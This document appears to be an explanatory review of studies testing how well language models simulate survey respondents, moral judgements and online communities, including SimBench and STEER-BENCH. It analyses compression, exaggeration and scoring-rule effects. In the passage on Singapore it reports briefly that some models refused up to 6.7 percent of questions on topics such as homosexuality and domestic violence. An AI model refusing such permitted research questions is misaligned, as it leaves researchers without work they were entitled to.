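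Bang and colleagues separated these two kinds of error using 246 questions from a weekly American poll that reports results for twenty groups, defined by demographic traits, ideology, party and 2024 vote. Predicting each group's answers from the overall result was as accurate as polling 15 people from that group. The strongest model's unaided predictions were as accurate as polling 27 people, and its predictions when the researchers put the overall result in its prompt were as accurate as polling 163. For a 60/40 question, these sample sizes correspond to typical errors of about 13, 9 and 4 points. The model evidently estimated the differences between groups well and the views of the public as a whole less well.

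Bang and colleagues found that a model beats the survey average, while Ratto found the opposite. The choice of groups may explain part of the difference. Ratto defined groups by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. Such groups differ little on many questions, so the average is hard to beat. Republicans and Democrats often differ a great deal, which makes the average a bad guess for both, and journalists constantly report how they differ. The two studies also used different models, and Ratto used persona prompts where Bang and colleagues asked for percentages.

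### Machine bias and misplaced differences

Boelaert and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "machine bias" for errors that follow no consistent social pattern. According to da Silva and colleagues, the study compared models' answers with responses from three waves of the World Values Survey on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust in other people. The researchers sorted respondents into as many as 687 narrow groups by country, survey wave, sex, age, education, employment and marital status, and wrote an interview-style prompt for each group. The models' answers varied too little from group to group, and the groups they represented best changed arbitrarily with the model and the topic. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that models simply reflect the views of the rich or of liberals.

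da Silva and colleagues reproduced these results, added newer models and scored 164 combinations of model version, question and answer method. The median accuracy was about 0.83, which sounds respectable. The median for structure, which measures whether the right groups differ, was about 0.06, and structure was the weakest of the three components in 159 of the 164 cases. Some models produced as much difference between groups as the survey had, or more, but they rarely put it between the right groups. Making a model's groups more distinct would therefore not be enough to repair it.

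A structure score near zero may make a model look worse than it is. When a survey is divided into hundreds of narrow groups, some will contain few respondents, so chance will affect how far apart the groups appear, and even a perfect model would score below 1. Most of the models were also fairly small open models, and 96 of the 164 combinations involved versions that da Silva and colleagues had given extra training for German or Mexican culture. The weekly American poll, with its large political groups and stronger models, is a much easier test. Still, chance can't explain why accuracy alone gave so little indication of the low structure scores.

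The extra training shows the same problem. Da Silva and colleagues trained models on answers based on Mexican survey results to adapt them to Mexico, leaving out the four questions used in the test. Agreement with the average Mexican answer rose by 0.038, but the overall fidelity score within Mexico fell by 0.010. The models moved closer to Mexicans in general without learning how Mexicans differ from one another.

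### How one model both compresses and exaggerates

On specific questions, Ratto's models erased differences in people's reports of access to services and other parts of daily life, but enlarged differences by education, sex and race or ethnicity. Smith reports that Pew's twins tended to err by exaggerating and by answering almost unanimously.

A model that always gives each persona's most likely answer can produce all of these errors. If 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another favour a policy, the model answers yes for everyone in the first group and no for everyone in the second, so a difference of 20 points becomes 100. An equally large difference disappears when both groups have the same majority. For example, if 90 percent of one group and 70 percent of the other say they can see a doctor when they need to, the model answers yes for everyone. This would fit Ratto's results if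 most people in every group report adequate access to services, although Ratto's study did not test this mechanism.

Part of the exaggeration in Pew's experiment may come from how the answers were collected. *Necessary for What?* (2026), an audit of what personal information synthetic respondents need, points out that Pew drew one answer per respondent, which can make an attitude that is common in a group look nearly unanimous. The audit scored the whole distribution of answers that a model gave for each profile, and found only small differences of the kind it tested for.

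Studies can also disagree about compression because they measure it differently. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) argues that models exaggerate the influence of demographic traits and political views. In the General Social Survey, people's political views explain about 10 percent of the variation in their attitudes to gender roles, but in the models' answers they explain 60 to 69 percent. For confidence in banks, the figures are 1.5 percent in the survey and up to 67 percent in the models' answers.

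A model can produce these percentages without putting liberals and conservatives too far apart, because the percentages also depend on how much answers vary within each group. For example, if two groups of equal size have average answers 1 point apart and a variance of 2.25 within each group, the difference between the groups adds 0.25 to the total variance, so membership explains 10 percent of it. If a model puts the averages only 0.6 points apart but the variance within each group is 0.06, the difference adds 0.09 to a total of 0.15. Membership then explains 60 percent of the variance and predicts a person's answer much better, even though the groups are closer together.

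Fuentes-Jofre and Candia used Chileans' policy choices to place them on a two-dimensional map, where people with similar preferences are close together. They did the same for people simulated by language models. For one model, Qwen3-32B, the average left-wing and right-wing people were 59 percent as far apart as in the real data, and the total variance was only 6 percent of the real variance. But a classifier using policy choices and basic personal details could tell left from right 92.5 percent of the time for the simulated people, compared with 67 percent for the real Chileans. Real people on the left often choose a proposal that the right prefers, but the simulated ones seldom did, because the model applied the political label in the prompt so consistently.

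The loss of variety was the most stable result in that study. In the main comparisons, which also covered 843 adults in France and 434 in Brazil, the variance of the synthetic population was between 0.4 and 10.5 percent of the human variance. It stayed below the human variance in all 270 repetitions of the analysis. Telling the models each person's position on the left–right scale made the political divide clearer, but it lowered their agreement with that person's actual choices in all six comparisons. Some of the people's real disagreements had little to do with left and right, and the label obscured them.

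In free-text answers, models can also make a group's members seem too alike and their experience too extreme. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024) compared what four models wrote as members of various groups with what real members wrote about themselves and what outsiders wrote when imitating them. The models' answers were less varied than people's on every type of question and for every group. On questions about race, outsiders overstated how hard it is to belong to a group, and the models overstated it even more.

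An average over topics can hide all of this. In the invented example below, two groups of equal size answer two questions, and the model understates the difference between the groups on one question and exaggerates it on the other.

| | Group A says yes | Group B says yes | Difference | Both groups together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a doctor, real | 70% | 40% | 30 points | 55% |
| Access to a doctor, model | 60% | 50% | 10 points | 55% |
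| Trust in the courts, real | 60% | 50% | 10 points | 55% |
| Trust in the courts, model | 70% | 40% | 30 points | 55% |

The model gets both totals and the average difference between the groups, 20 points, exactly right. But a health service that relied on it would see only a third of the real gap in access to a doctor, and a newspaper would report a divide over the courts three times as wide as the real one.

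### Wording, answer format and causes

A few words in a prompt can reverse the apparent politics of simulated respondents. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia first gave Qwen3-32B each Chilean's left–right position as a number, without explaining the scale. They measured how strongly each proposal divided left from right, in reality and in the model's answers. The correlation between the two was −0.44, so the model tended to attribute the left's favourite proposals to the right. When they added that one end of the scale meant extreme left and the other extreme right, the correlation rose to 0.41. The model may just have misread the scale at first, but a researcher who used only the first prompt might have concluded that it had Chilean politics backwards.

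The new labels changed 28 percent of the model's choices in Chile, yet the synthetic population became even less varied. Compression therefore seems more likely than any particular political error to be a lasting property of these models. In the tests without labels, swapping the order of the two proposals also changed between 12 and 31 percent of the choices.

*Probable but Not Valid* (2026) compares 47 language models with models that output only probabilities. It cites earlier evidence that correcting for the order and labels of answers moves models' survey responses closer to an even split among the options. Some of what looks like an opinion is apparently a preference for a position or a letter. The paper also notes that developers can change a deployed model without announcing it, and that newer versions are not always better. Results for "ChatGPT" or "Claude" therefore apply only to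 the version in use at the time of the test.

*Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) compared ways of presenting the same facts about Americans in a 2022 survey on public health during the pandemic. One version used the wording "You are a 45 years old male", and others presented the profile as a formal survey record. Changes that made the model match more individuals could worsen its match with the overall spread of answers. One would expect this if a prompt encourages the model to give its best guess for each person.

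Differences in prompts and measures may help explain why the literature is so divided. *Missing the Margins* (2025), a systematic review, found that studies reach opposite conclusions about how well models represent demographic groups, even when they examine the same populations with similar methods and models. One study may find that a model represents Americans well and another that it represents them poorly, and both can be correct for the prompts and measures they used.

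Even if a result held for every prompt, its cause would still be unclear. The errors for Black adults in Pew's experiment could come from a shortage of text by Black Americans, from training that makes models cautious about race, or from drawing a single answer per person. All three would produce the same gap in the results, so to separate them researchers have to change something, such as the training data, the stage of training or the form of the question.

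Bang and colleagues varied the real survey results that a model sees before it answers. On four weekly reports from the American poll, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 30 respondents without any such results. Recent results from other American pollsters raised this to 31, the previous week's report to 33, and results from other questions in the same survey to 54. The model's main problem was evidently not a lack of news about public opinion that month. Much of the gain came from closely related questions, such as ratings of other politicians on the same scale, but four strong models improved by 28 to 41 percent even without a closely related question. Some of their error therefore seems to be shared across a survey's questions, and a model can correct it once it sees how that survey's respondents answer.

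Comparisons between topics can also mislead because survey questions are more divisive on some subjects than on others. A health survey may ask mostly about habits that nearly everyone shares, while a politics survey asks about policies that split the country. Surveys also differ in how many answers they offer and whether those answers form a scale. A model that understates disagreement on every topic could therefore do worse on politics than on health, even if politics is no harder to represent, because people disagree more on the political questions.

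## Whether models fail most where people disagree most

Researchers need questions on many subjects, including some that divide people and some that don't, to tell whether a model fails because the topic is hard or because people disagree. SimBench, a benchmark that Hu and colleagues released in October 2025, has 20 datasets, including opinion polls from four continents, personality questionnaires, gambles, moral dilemmas, general knowledge tests and ratings of jokes.

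### What a score of 40 means

Hu and colleagues turned every question into multiple choice and built two tests, which they gave to 45 models. In the first test's 7,167 cases, models predict the answers of a dataset's whole population, such as American workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site. The second test's 6,343 cases come from five large surveys, and models predict the answers of people with one particular trait, such as being aged 30 to 49.

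The score compares a model with the least informed guess possible, which gives every answer an equal share. If $p$ is the human distribution, $q$ the model's prediction and $u$ the equal-shares guess,

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{TV(p,q)}{TV(p,u)}\right).$$

A perfect prediction scores 100. A model scores zero if its prediction is as far from the real answers as an equal split across the answer options would be, and below zero if it is further away. If people split 80/20 on a yes-or-no question, predicting 50/50 is off by 0.30. A model that predicts 70/30 is off by 0.10 and scores 67, while one that predicts 40/60 is off by 0.40 and scores −33.

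This formula divides by zero when people split exactly evenly. In the ICLR 2026 version of the paper, Hu and colleagues instead divide by the average distance of the equal-shares guess over the whole dataset. The main results are identical in both versions, so the team probably calculated them with the second formula from the start.

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Its predictions were on average 0.19 away from the real answers, compared with 0.35 for giving every answer an equal share. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 scored about 34.5, and the best base model, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, scored 15.9. Ten models, all small, scored below zero.

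These models date from early 2025 or before, and nobody appears to have published SimBench scores for their successors. Newer models would probably do better, because scores generally rose with size within each family of models and, across eight models, had a correlation of 0.94 with results on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning. Extra reasoning time made little difference, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet scoring 39.5 when it could reason at length. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 the highest score, 44.55, on a different benchmark that uses long records of people's online behaviour, but the two scales are not comparable.

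### Good at polls, bad at jokes

The averages conceal very large differences between datasets.

| Dataset | What people did | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | Judged the safety of chatbot conversations | 78.0 | 79.6 |
| OpinionQA | Answered American opinion polls | 67.2 | 64.3 |
| Afrobarometer | Answered African opinion polls | 47.8 | 48.7 |
| ConspiracyCorr | Rated conspiracy theories | 30.1 | 16.0 |
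| OSPsychRWAS | Filled in a questionnaire on right-wing authoritarianism | 27.0 | 61.9 |
| Latinobarómetro | Answered Latin American opinion polls | 19.6 | 2.2 |
| Choices13k | Chose between two gambles | 5.5 | −12.2 |
| OSPsychMACH | Filled in a questionnaire on Machiavellianism | −9.2 | −15.8 |
| Jester | Rated jokes | −19.2 | −7.8 |
| Moral Machine | Chose whom a self-driving car should spare | −38.2 | −47.7 |

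Hu and colleagues suggest that alignment training makes it harder for models to imitate unpleasant or unusual people, citing Machiavellianism, conspiracy theories and humour as examples. This may be right about Machiavellianism, but the five best models scored between 16 and 33 on conspiracy theories, clearly better than predicting equal shares, and GPT-4.1 did very well on authoritarianism. The models also did best on judgements of chatbot safety, where developers train them to be especially careful. Gambles are not a sensitive topic, and the low scores there may partly reflect noisy human data, since each gamble had on average only 17 respondents. If a population is evenly split, a sample of 17 typically misses the true percentage by about 10 points.

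### Gains on consensus questions, losses on contested ones

For SimBench's central result, Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their post-trained assistant versions. On each question, they subtracted the base model's score from the assistant's. They then sorted the questions into 25 bins by the entropy of people's answers and averaged the differences within each bin.

On questions where people nearly all agreed, the assistants scored up to 40 points higher than their base models. This advantage shrank steadily as disagreement grew and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, or roughly a 76 to 24 split on a yes-or-no question. On more divided questions, the assistants did worse than the base models. The correlation between a bin's entropy and its average gain was −0.94. Hu and colleagues attribute this pattern to mode seeking.

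They also ran a mediation analysis, which divides the effect of post-training into a part that works through lower entropy and a part that doesn't. Post-training lowered the entropy of a model's predictions by 0.11 on the scale from 0 to 1, holding constant the dataset, the model family and how much people disagreed. In a second estimate, which accounted for post-training, a full unit of extra entropy went with a score 15.6 points higher. Multiplying the two estimates before rounding gives a loss of 1.74 points through lower entropy. The other part was a gain of 6.46 points, for a net gain of 4.72.

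Hu and colleagues think the 6.46 points come mostly from better instruction-following. However, the figure also reflects every other difference between the two kinds of model. One is that the researchers read token probabilities from the base models but asked the assistants for percentages. The loss of 1.74 is an average over all questions. It could be much larger on the most contested questions, because wider predictions help on those and hurt on consensus ones.

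Training on human data doesn't have to narrow a model's answers. The Centaur models are versions of Llama 3.1 that other researchers trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. Among the 70-billion-parameter models, the base model scored 1.2, Centaur 8.5 and the ordinary assistant 16.6. The assistant did best on consensus questions and got worse as disagreement grew, while Centaur improved. Among the 8-billion-parameter models, the one trained on experiments scored 14.5, against 4.1 for the base model and −0.2 for the assistant.

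### Whether the scoring rule produces the pattern

A uniform guess is close to the truth when opinion is widely spread, and this affects every result above. The table shows three ways of answering a yes-or-no question, with scores in the last column calculated using the formula for single questions.

| People's answers | Entropy | Distance of equal shares | Distance if everyone gives the majority answer | Score of a model that is 5 points off |
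|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95/5 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 89 |
| 80/20 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 83 |
| 60/40 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 50 |

The same 5-point error lowers the score by 11 points on the consensus question and by 50 on the contested one. Dividing by a dataset's average removes this problem when comparing questions within a dataset, but not when comparing datasets, because a dataset full of contested questions has a low average.

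This probably explains part of the very poor scores on the Moral Machine. In an appendix, Hu and colleagues model the plain distance between 27 language models' predictions and people's responses, rather than the score. At equal entropy, the average distance on the Moral Machine was 0.04 smaller than on Afrobarometer, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores on the two are 86 points apart. Jokes remained hard to predict, with a distance 0.11 greater than Afrobarometer's.

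The scoring rule can't explain why post-training helps on some questions and hurts on others, because on any one question the model closer to people gets the higher score, whatever the divisor. The pattern also appears in the raw distances. As human disagreement went from none to its maximum, the assistants' distance from people rose by 0.10 and the base models' fell by 0.25.

But a base model can do better on contested questions even if it captures nothing about people's opinions. Suppose one model always gives every answer an equal share and another puts everyone on the majority answer. On yes-or-no questions, the majority model is closer to people when more than 75 percent agree, and the equal-shares model is closer when fewer do. They tie at a 75/25 split, which has an entropy of 0.81. With three to five options, and the remaining people spread evenly over the other answers, they tie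 at an entropy between 0.76 and 0.79. These values are close to the observed crossover, which was near 0.8.

This match may be partly a coincidence, because the real assistants were much less extreme than the majority model, whose distance on yes-or-no questions would rise by 0.5. Still, many base models were fairly close to equal shares, as their low scores show. Their advantage on the most contested questions is therefore good evidence that post-training narrows a model's predictions, but weak evidence that base models understand disagreement better.

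The correlation of −0.94 also makes entropy look like a better predictor than it is. Each of the 25 points averages many predictions, so most of the variation between questions cancels out. In the appendix's analysis of 207,837 single predictions, entropy, dataset and model together explained only 17 percent of the variation in distance. Knowing that a question is contested therefore does little to help predict how far off a model will be on it.

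No one knows a question's entropy before surveying people. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) tries to predict a model's error from the question's wording and the respondents' demographics. This approach looked promising for one way of querying the model but unsuitable for another.

Tests that score predictions for individuals have a more basic problem, which is that even a model that gives everybody the correct average answer will err most where people differ most. Its typical error on a question is exactly the spread of people's answers. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) compared a language model's errors with the errors from always giving the average on 133 questions and found a correlation of 0.71. Much of the apparent difficulty of contested questions in such tests is therefore just the difficulty of guessing an individual's answer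 from the average.

High accuracy on individuals can be equally uninformative when nearly everyone gives the same answer. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) avoids this by measuring how much a model's predictions add to real responses. For each of 133 questions from an American election survey, the method gives the predictions a weight, which is zero if they contain no useful information about individuals. The model was right 95 percent of the time about whether a person was registered to vote, and those predictions received a weight of 0.49. The weight was zero on 40 questions. On politically sensitive topics, the model tended to give nearly everyone the same answer.

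### Moral dilemmas

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of evidence, 22,451 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did in an everyday conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one, a parent refused to pay for a brother's graduate school. Because models' training data probably includes much of this forum, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini retell each story in neutral terms and kept only the 7.2 percent that GPT-4o-mini never identified as coming from the forum. Their Moral Dilemma Dataset has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgements, about 32 per dilemma.

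Ten models judged each dilemma as many times as people had, and the researchers compared the models' share of "acceptable" verdicts with the human share. The best single models, all from OpenAI, differed from the human share by 25 percentage points on average, and the Claude models by 28. Pooling verdicts from all the models reduced the gap to 22 points. Giving the models ages and genders drawn from the forum's users worked no better than using OpenAI's models without personas.

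The models' verdicts were close to people's on dilemmas with at least 90 percent agreement. On the most evenly divided dilemmas, the OpenAI models' verdicts differed from people's by about 34 points and the pool's by about 30. If people are split 50 to 50, a 34-point gap means the model's verdicts are split 84 to 16. An earlier version of the paper, by Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), reports that the models' most common verdict on these dilemmas was usually "acceptable".

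A rule that always predicts an even split, whatever the dilemma, misses by about 5 points on dilemmas with 50 to 60 percent agreement and by about 45 on those with 90 to 100 percent. According to the earlier version, the five bands of agreement were nearly equal in size, so the rule's average error would be about 25 points, the same as the best single models. The models are much more accurate than the rule on consensus dilemmas but much less accurate on contested ones.

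This supports SimBench's finding that assistants do worse on contested questions, using the same method throughout and stories instead of survey questions. It can't show that post-training is responsible, because the researchers tested no base models. The commenters on one English-language forum are also not a representative sample of any country's population.

People gave a wider range of reasons than the models did. Russo and colleagues sorted the values in the written explanations into 60 types, such as honesty and compassion. The ten most common types in each group made up 81.6 percent of the models' mentions and 35.2 percent of people's. Nine of the ten were the same on both lists, but autonomy made up 22.3 percent of the models' mentions, against 5.5 percent of people's. For a typical dilemma, the entropy of the values, a measure of their variety, was 0.57 for people and 0.46 for models,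 and the difference was greatest where people disagreed most.

The researchers then gave the model a few values to reason from each time, drawn at random according to how often people mention them on similar topics. This reduced the average gap from 22 points to 8, and from 24 to 11 on 300 new dilemmas. On the most divided dilemmas, the gap fell from 31 points to 5. A 5-point gap is no better than the even-split rule would achieve, so this drop may only mean that varied prompts produce varied verdicts. But more variety alone would have widened the gap on the consensus dilemmas, and the overall average improved a great deal. The models could evidently produce something close to people's range of verdicts when the prompt supplied the variety, so a lack of information about moral disagreement was probably not the main obstacle.

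A model could still give more varied answers to the wrong questions. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) had a model rank 22 survey questions by their average answer and by how much the answers vary. The model's ranking by average answer matched people's much better (a correlation of 0.71) than its ranking by variance did (0.31). Chance in the human data explains little of this, since two random halves of the respondents correlated at 0.98 on averages and 0.92 on variance.

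### Religious groups and religious questions

SimBench's test of particular groups compares a model's score for a group with its score for the general population on the same question. The table gives the average drop in score for the five best models.

| Trait that defines the group | Change in score | 95 percent margin |
|---|---|---|
| Religiosity or religious practice | −9.91 | ±1.59 |
| Political affiliation or ideology | −4.97 | ±1.28 |
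| Religious affiliation | −4.83 | ±1.16 |
| Income or social standing | −4.51 | ±1.23 |
| Age | −1.50 | ±0.85 |
| Gender | −1.24 | ±0.72 |

Religiosity clearly comes last, but the margins of error for politics, religious affiliation and income overlap so much that their order means little. Hu and colleagues warn that they chose questions on which groups differ most, so the losses are probably larger than on ordinary questions.

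The ranking may also depend more on how much groups differ than on how well models simulate them. Suppose that half of a country considers religion important, including 90 percent of weekly worshippers and 52 percent of women. A model that ignores the group description and always answers 50 percent will be off by 40 points for worshippers and 2 points for women. With such a model, any trait that divides people sharply will look hard to simulate. To find out whether religion is hard to simulate for other reasons, researchers would have to compare religious groups with other groups that differ just as much from the population.

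In this example, the model does worst on a group whose members nearly all agree. The worshippers' answers have an entropy of 0.47, while the country's have the maximum of 1. Disagreement between groups can therefore cause large errors even when the members of each group mostly agree. SimBench's main analysis measures only the spread of answers within whole populations.

More recent models show a similar ranking of traits. On a question about vaccine safety, *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini were all less accurate for Republicans than for Democrats, and about equally accurate for women and men. With other traits held constant, the expected error was between 0.3 and 1.2 answer categories larger for the most Republican respondents than for the most Democratic, depending on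 the model. This could be because the models misrepresent what Republicans think, or because Republicans' opinions vary more, which would make individuals harder to predict.

*Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) compares models with survey answers on 19 moral issues from the World Values Survey in 55 countries and eight from a Pew survey in 39. It calculates a model's moral score for each country and issue from the probabilities the model gives to pairs of sentences, such as "In the United States abortion is always justifiable" and the same sentence with "never" in place of "always". Countries differ most on sex before marriage and homosexuality, where the variance of their average answers was 0.219 and 0.209 on a scale from −1 to 1. The models' scores for these issues varied much less, with variances between 0.001 and 0.018.

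This is weak evidence about current systems. The models were versions of GPT-2, OPT, BLOOM and Qwen with fewer than 800 million parameters, far smaller than today's assistants. Their scores are differences between log probabilities, which are not in the same units as survey answers, so comparing the two variances directly is doubtful. The models' variance was also tiny on nearly every issue, so the shortfall was bound to be largest where countries disagree most. A fairer test is whether the models varied more on the issues that divide countries more. The correlations were slightly negative for the World Values Survey, and none was statistically significant in either survey. Post-training can't explain the results for GPT-2 and OPT, which had none.

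Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, studied 2,012 people in Singapore, whom they divided into 98 overlapping subgroups by sex, age, ethnicity and religion. They found each subgroup's most common answer to each of 214 questions, and used entropy to measure how much these answers varied across the subgroups. The subgroups differed most on religious values, with an average entropy of 0.318, followed by science and technology at 0.292 and political culture at 0.259. They differed least on trust and social ties, at 0.084.

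These figures describe Singaporeans, not model errors. Tan and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 correctly predicted a subgroup's most common answer 57.4 percent of the time, while seven smaller open models averaged 45 percent. Among Chinese Singaporeans, the open models' accuracy was 49 percent for both Protestants and people without a religion, 47 percent for Catholics and 44 percent for Buddhists. So being religious does not in itself make a group hard to simulate. The amount of training text by and about people of that religion may matter more.

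Some models also refused up to 6.7 percent of the questions, including ones on homosexuality and domestic violence. These topics are equally sensitive for a cautious assistant, but in Mohammadi and colleagues' data, homosexuality was among the issues that divided countries most, while a man beating his wife was among those that divided them least.

It is still unknown whether religious questions remain hard at equal entropy. SimBench shows that entropy can't account for all the differences between kinds of question. At equal entropy, the average distance was 0.23 greater for jokes than for a personality questionnaire. That is more than twice the 0.10 rise in the assistants' distance between complete agreement and maximum disagreement. But Hu and colleagues grouped the questions by dataset, and most of the large surveys mix many subjects, so this comparison doesn't isolate religious questions.

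The International Social Survey Programme asks about a different subject each year, and SimBench includes its surveys on religion, health, inequality, the environment and social networks. To test whether disagreement alone explains why models do worse on religious questions, researchers could pair each one with a question from another year that has the same entropy, the same number of answer options and equally large differences between groups. If the models still matched people less closely on the religious questions, disagreement could not be the only reason.

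## Tests on online communities, from parenting to politics

The models in SimBench lost the most accuracy on groups defined by religiosity, but religion was one of the easier subjects in a test built from Reddit discussions. Reddit consists of thousands of forums, or subreddits, each with its own subject and regular members. Many have a natural opponent, such as r/Christianity for r/atheism. People there argue in their own words, often about things pollsters rarely ask about, and vote each other's comments up or down.

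### Thirty pairs of opposed communities

*STEER-BENCH* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 13 models could answer as members of particular subreddits, using 30 pairs of communities in 19 domains. Some pairs are political or religious opponents, such as r/Liberal and r/Conservative, or r/exmuslim and r/islam. Others differ in diet or taste, such as r/keto and r/vegan, or the fans of two games consoles.

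Chen and colleagues collected posts and comments from 2024, used software to sort them into topics, and kept up to 20 topics per pair of communities that both had discussed at length. For each topic, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 50 comments from each community, labelled only "r/A" and "r/B" so that it would rely on the comments rather than prior knowledge of the subreddits. They told it to look for questions that the two communities would answer differently. GPT-4o wrote three open questions with a short answer for each community, and two multiple-choice questions with four options, marking the option each community would pick. The researchers repeated this four times per topic with fresh comments and removed unclear answers such as "not discussed". This left about 5,500 items, each pairing a question with one community's answer.

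The open questions served as examples for the models. The table gives the percentage of items that three of the models got right under each of the five prompting conditions.

| What the model received with the question | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.9 | 54.5 | 54.3 |
| 12 of the community's answers on other topics | 58.2 | 58.5 | 53.6 |
| The subreddit's name | 60.7 | 60.9 | 62.0 |
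| 12 of its answers on the same topic | 64.3 | 62.9 | 60.2 |
| Same-topic answers and the name | 64.6 | 63.1 | 59.8 |

Llama's 64.6 was the best result of any model. Claude did best with the name alone, perhaps because it had already learned more about the subreddits in training. Tripling the number of examples changed little, and training models on the examples mostly worked worse than putting them in the prompt. In the appendix, the prompt for examples alone includes the subreddit's name and the prompt for examples plus name doesn't, which leaves some doubt about those two conditions. These three models score almost the same in both, so the doubt matters little for them.

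A score of 65 percent is well above the 25 percent expected from random guessing, but a model can get about half the items right without knowing which community it is answering for. It can rule out implausible options, though it can be right for only one of the two communities whenever their answers differ. These models got slightly more than half, so GPT-4o must have given both communities the same answer on some questions. Telling these three models about the community added about ten points at most. Some other models gained more. The small Mistral-7B rose 16 points, from 48 to 64 percent, when it was given same-topic answers.

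The comparison with people is also unreliable. Chen and colleagues report that human experts reached 81 percent. These experts were four volunteers familiar with Reddit. They chose between two options, while the models chose among four, and the researchers combined the volunteers' votes. The main text gives the figure as a Cohen's kappa of 0.815, which measures agreement beyond chance. If two answers are equally common, that kappa means people and GPT-4o agreed about 91 percent of the time. People may well be better at this task than the models were, but the 16-point gap doesn't measure by how much.

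### What a model does with the parenting pair

The parenting domain compares r/Parenting with r/childfree, a forum for people who don't want children. The two communities share fifteen topics, including babies' sleep, sterilisation, food, pets, names, birthday parties, holidays and grandparents. Two questions per topic in each of four rounds, answered for both communities, would make 240 items, of which 233 remained.

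Here is an invented question of the same kind, on the topic of holidays: "What matters most when you choose a beach hotel?"

| Option | Whose answer it is |
|---|---|
| A. A kitchen and a shallow pool | r/Parenting |
| B. A rule that guests must be adults | r/childfree |
| C. The lowest price | Neither |
| D. A short walk to the bars | Neither |

A model answering for r/Parenting might first see a dozen short answers that GPT-4o wrote from that community's comments about holidays. It then replies with a single letter. Picking B means taking the wrong side, and C counts as equally wrong under this scoring, although many real parents choose hotels by price.

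With same-topic examples, Qwen2.5-32B got 63.9 percent of the parenting items right, Llama 3.3 70B 62.7, GPT-4o-mini 61.8 and Claude Sonnet 58.8. The smallest Llama got 30.0. With 233 items, chance typically shifts a score by about 3 points, so none of the leading models is clearly best. All of the models date from early 2025 or before.

These scores concern a disagreement between parents and people who avoid becoming parents. They don't cover disputes among parents, and the fifteen topics don't include discipline or vaccination. The closest substitute is the education domain, which compares r/Teachers with r/homeschool on topics that include vaccines, religion and learning to read, though this still contrasts a profession with a group of parents. Llama 3.3 70B scored 64.8 percent in that domain.

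There seems to be no published test of whether models know how parents divide over smacking, vaccination or the choice of school. The data for one would not be hard to gather. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed a representative sample of American parents with children aged 12 or under, and also collected 29,295 posts and 853,209 comments from r/Parenting over six months. A similar combination of survey and forum data could show what share of parents hold each view and the reasons they give for it.

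### Which subjects were easy

Chen and colleagues describe diet, religion and self-improvement as easy domains, and music and technology as hard ones. They suggest that communities with clearly stated norms are easier to imitate than communities that share only a preference. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with same-topic examples.

| Domain | Items | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet |
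|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 32 | 81.2 | 68.8 | 75.0 | 68.8 |
| Diet | 158 | 73.4 | 70.9 | 71.5 | 62.7 |
| Self-improvement | 412 | 69.7 | 68.4 | 68.9 | 63.6 |
| Religion | 505 | 68.7 | 71.1 | 69.5 | 66.1 |
| Technology | 347 | 65.4 | 64.0 | 67.1 | 61.1 |
| Parenting | 233 | 63.9 | 62.7 | 61.8 | 58.8 |
| Politics | 671 | 61.5 | 64.2 | 60.5 | 58.1 |
| Gender | 675 | 59.7 | 59.7 | 60.9 | 56.0 |
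| Music | 48 | 52.1 | 50.0 | 58.3 | 45.8 |

The explanation fits diet, religion and music, but not the rest of the table. All four models did better on technology than on gender or parenting, and three did better on technology than on politics. Yet feminists and men's rights activists have norms at least as explicit as those of Apple and Android users. The music result rests on 48 items about classical and electronic music, so chance could easily shift it by 7 points.

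Abortion produced the widest range of scores, from 28.1 percent for the smallest Llama to 81.2 for Qwen2.5-32B. Chen and colleagues think controversial subjects demand an understanding that only some models have. However, the abortion test had only 32 items, so these scores represent 9 and 26 correct answers. The smallest Llama also scored only 34 percent on sports, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 31 percent on abortion and 29 on sports. Refusals could lower a model's score on abortion, but they would hardly explain equally poor results on basketball. DeepSeek-V3 is a capable model, so its near-random scores in every domain suggest a problem with the format of its answers.

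### A typical answer and a spread of answers

Religion can be an easy topic for models on STEER-BENCH and a hard one on surveys because the two tests require different kinds of knowledge. Each STEER-BENCH item has one correct answer, the one GPT-4o judged typical of the community. A survey benchmark compares the percentages of people who chose each answer, so a model also has to know how many members of a group disagree with the typical answer.

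Suppose 70 percent of r/Christianity would choose one answer to a question about hell, 20 percent another and 10 percent a third, and GPT-4o marked the most popular answer as the community's.

| Model's answers | STEER-BENCH score | Total variation distance from the community |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most popular answer | 100% | 0.30 |
| 70, 20 and 10 percent, like the members | 70% | 0 |

The model that represents the community perfectly gets the lower score. This kind of test therefore rewards the narrowing that preference training tends to produce, and a model can become easier to steer towards a typical stance while representing the community less faithfully. Religion suits such a test well because atheists and Christians disagree by definition about whether God exists. A model can infer many of their other answers from that disagreement without knowing how many Christians doubt that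 hell exists.

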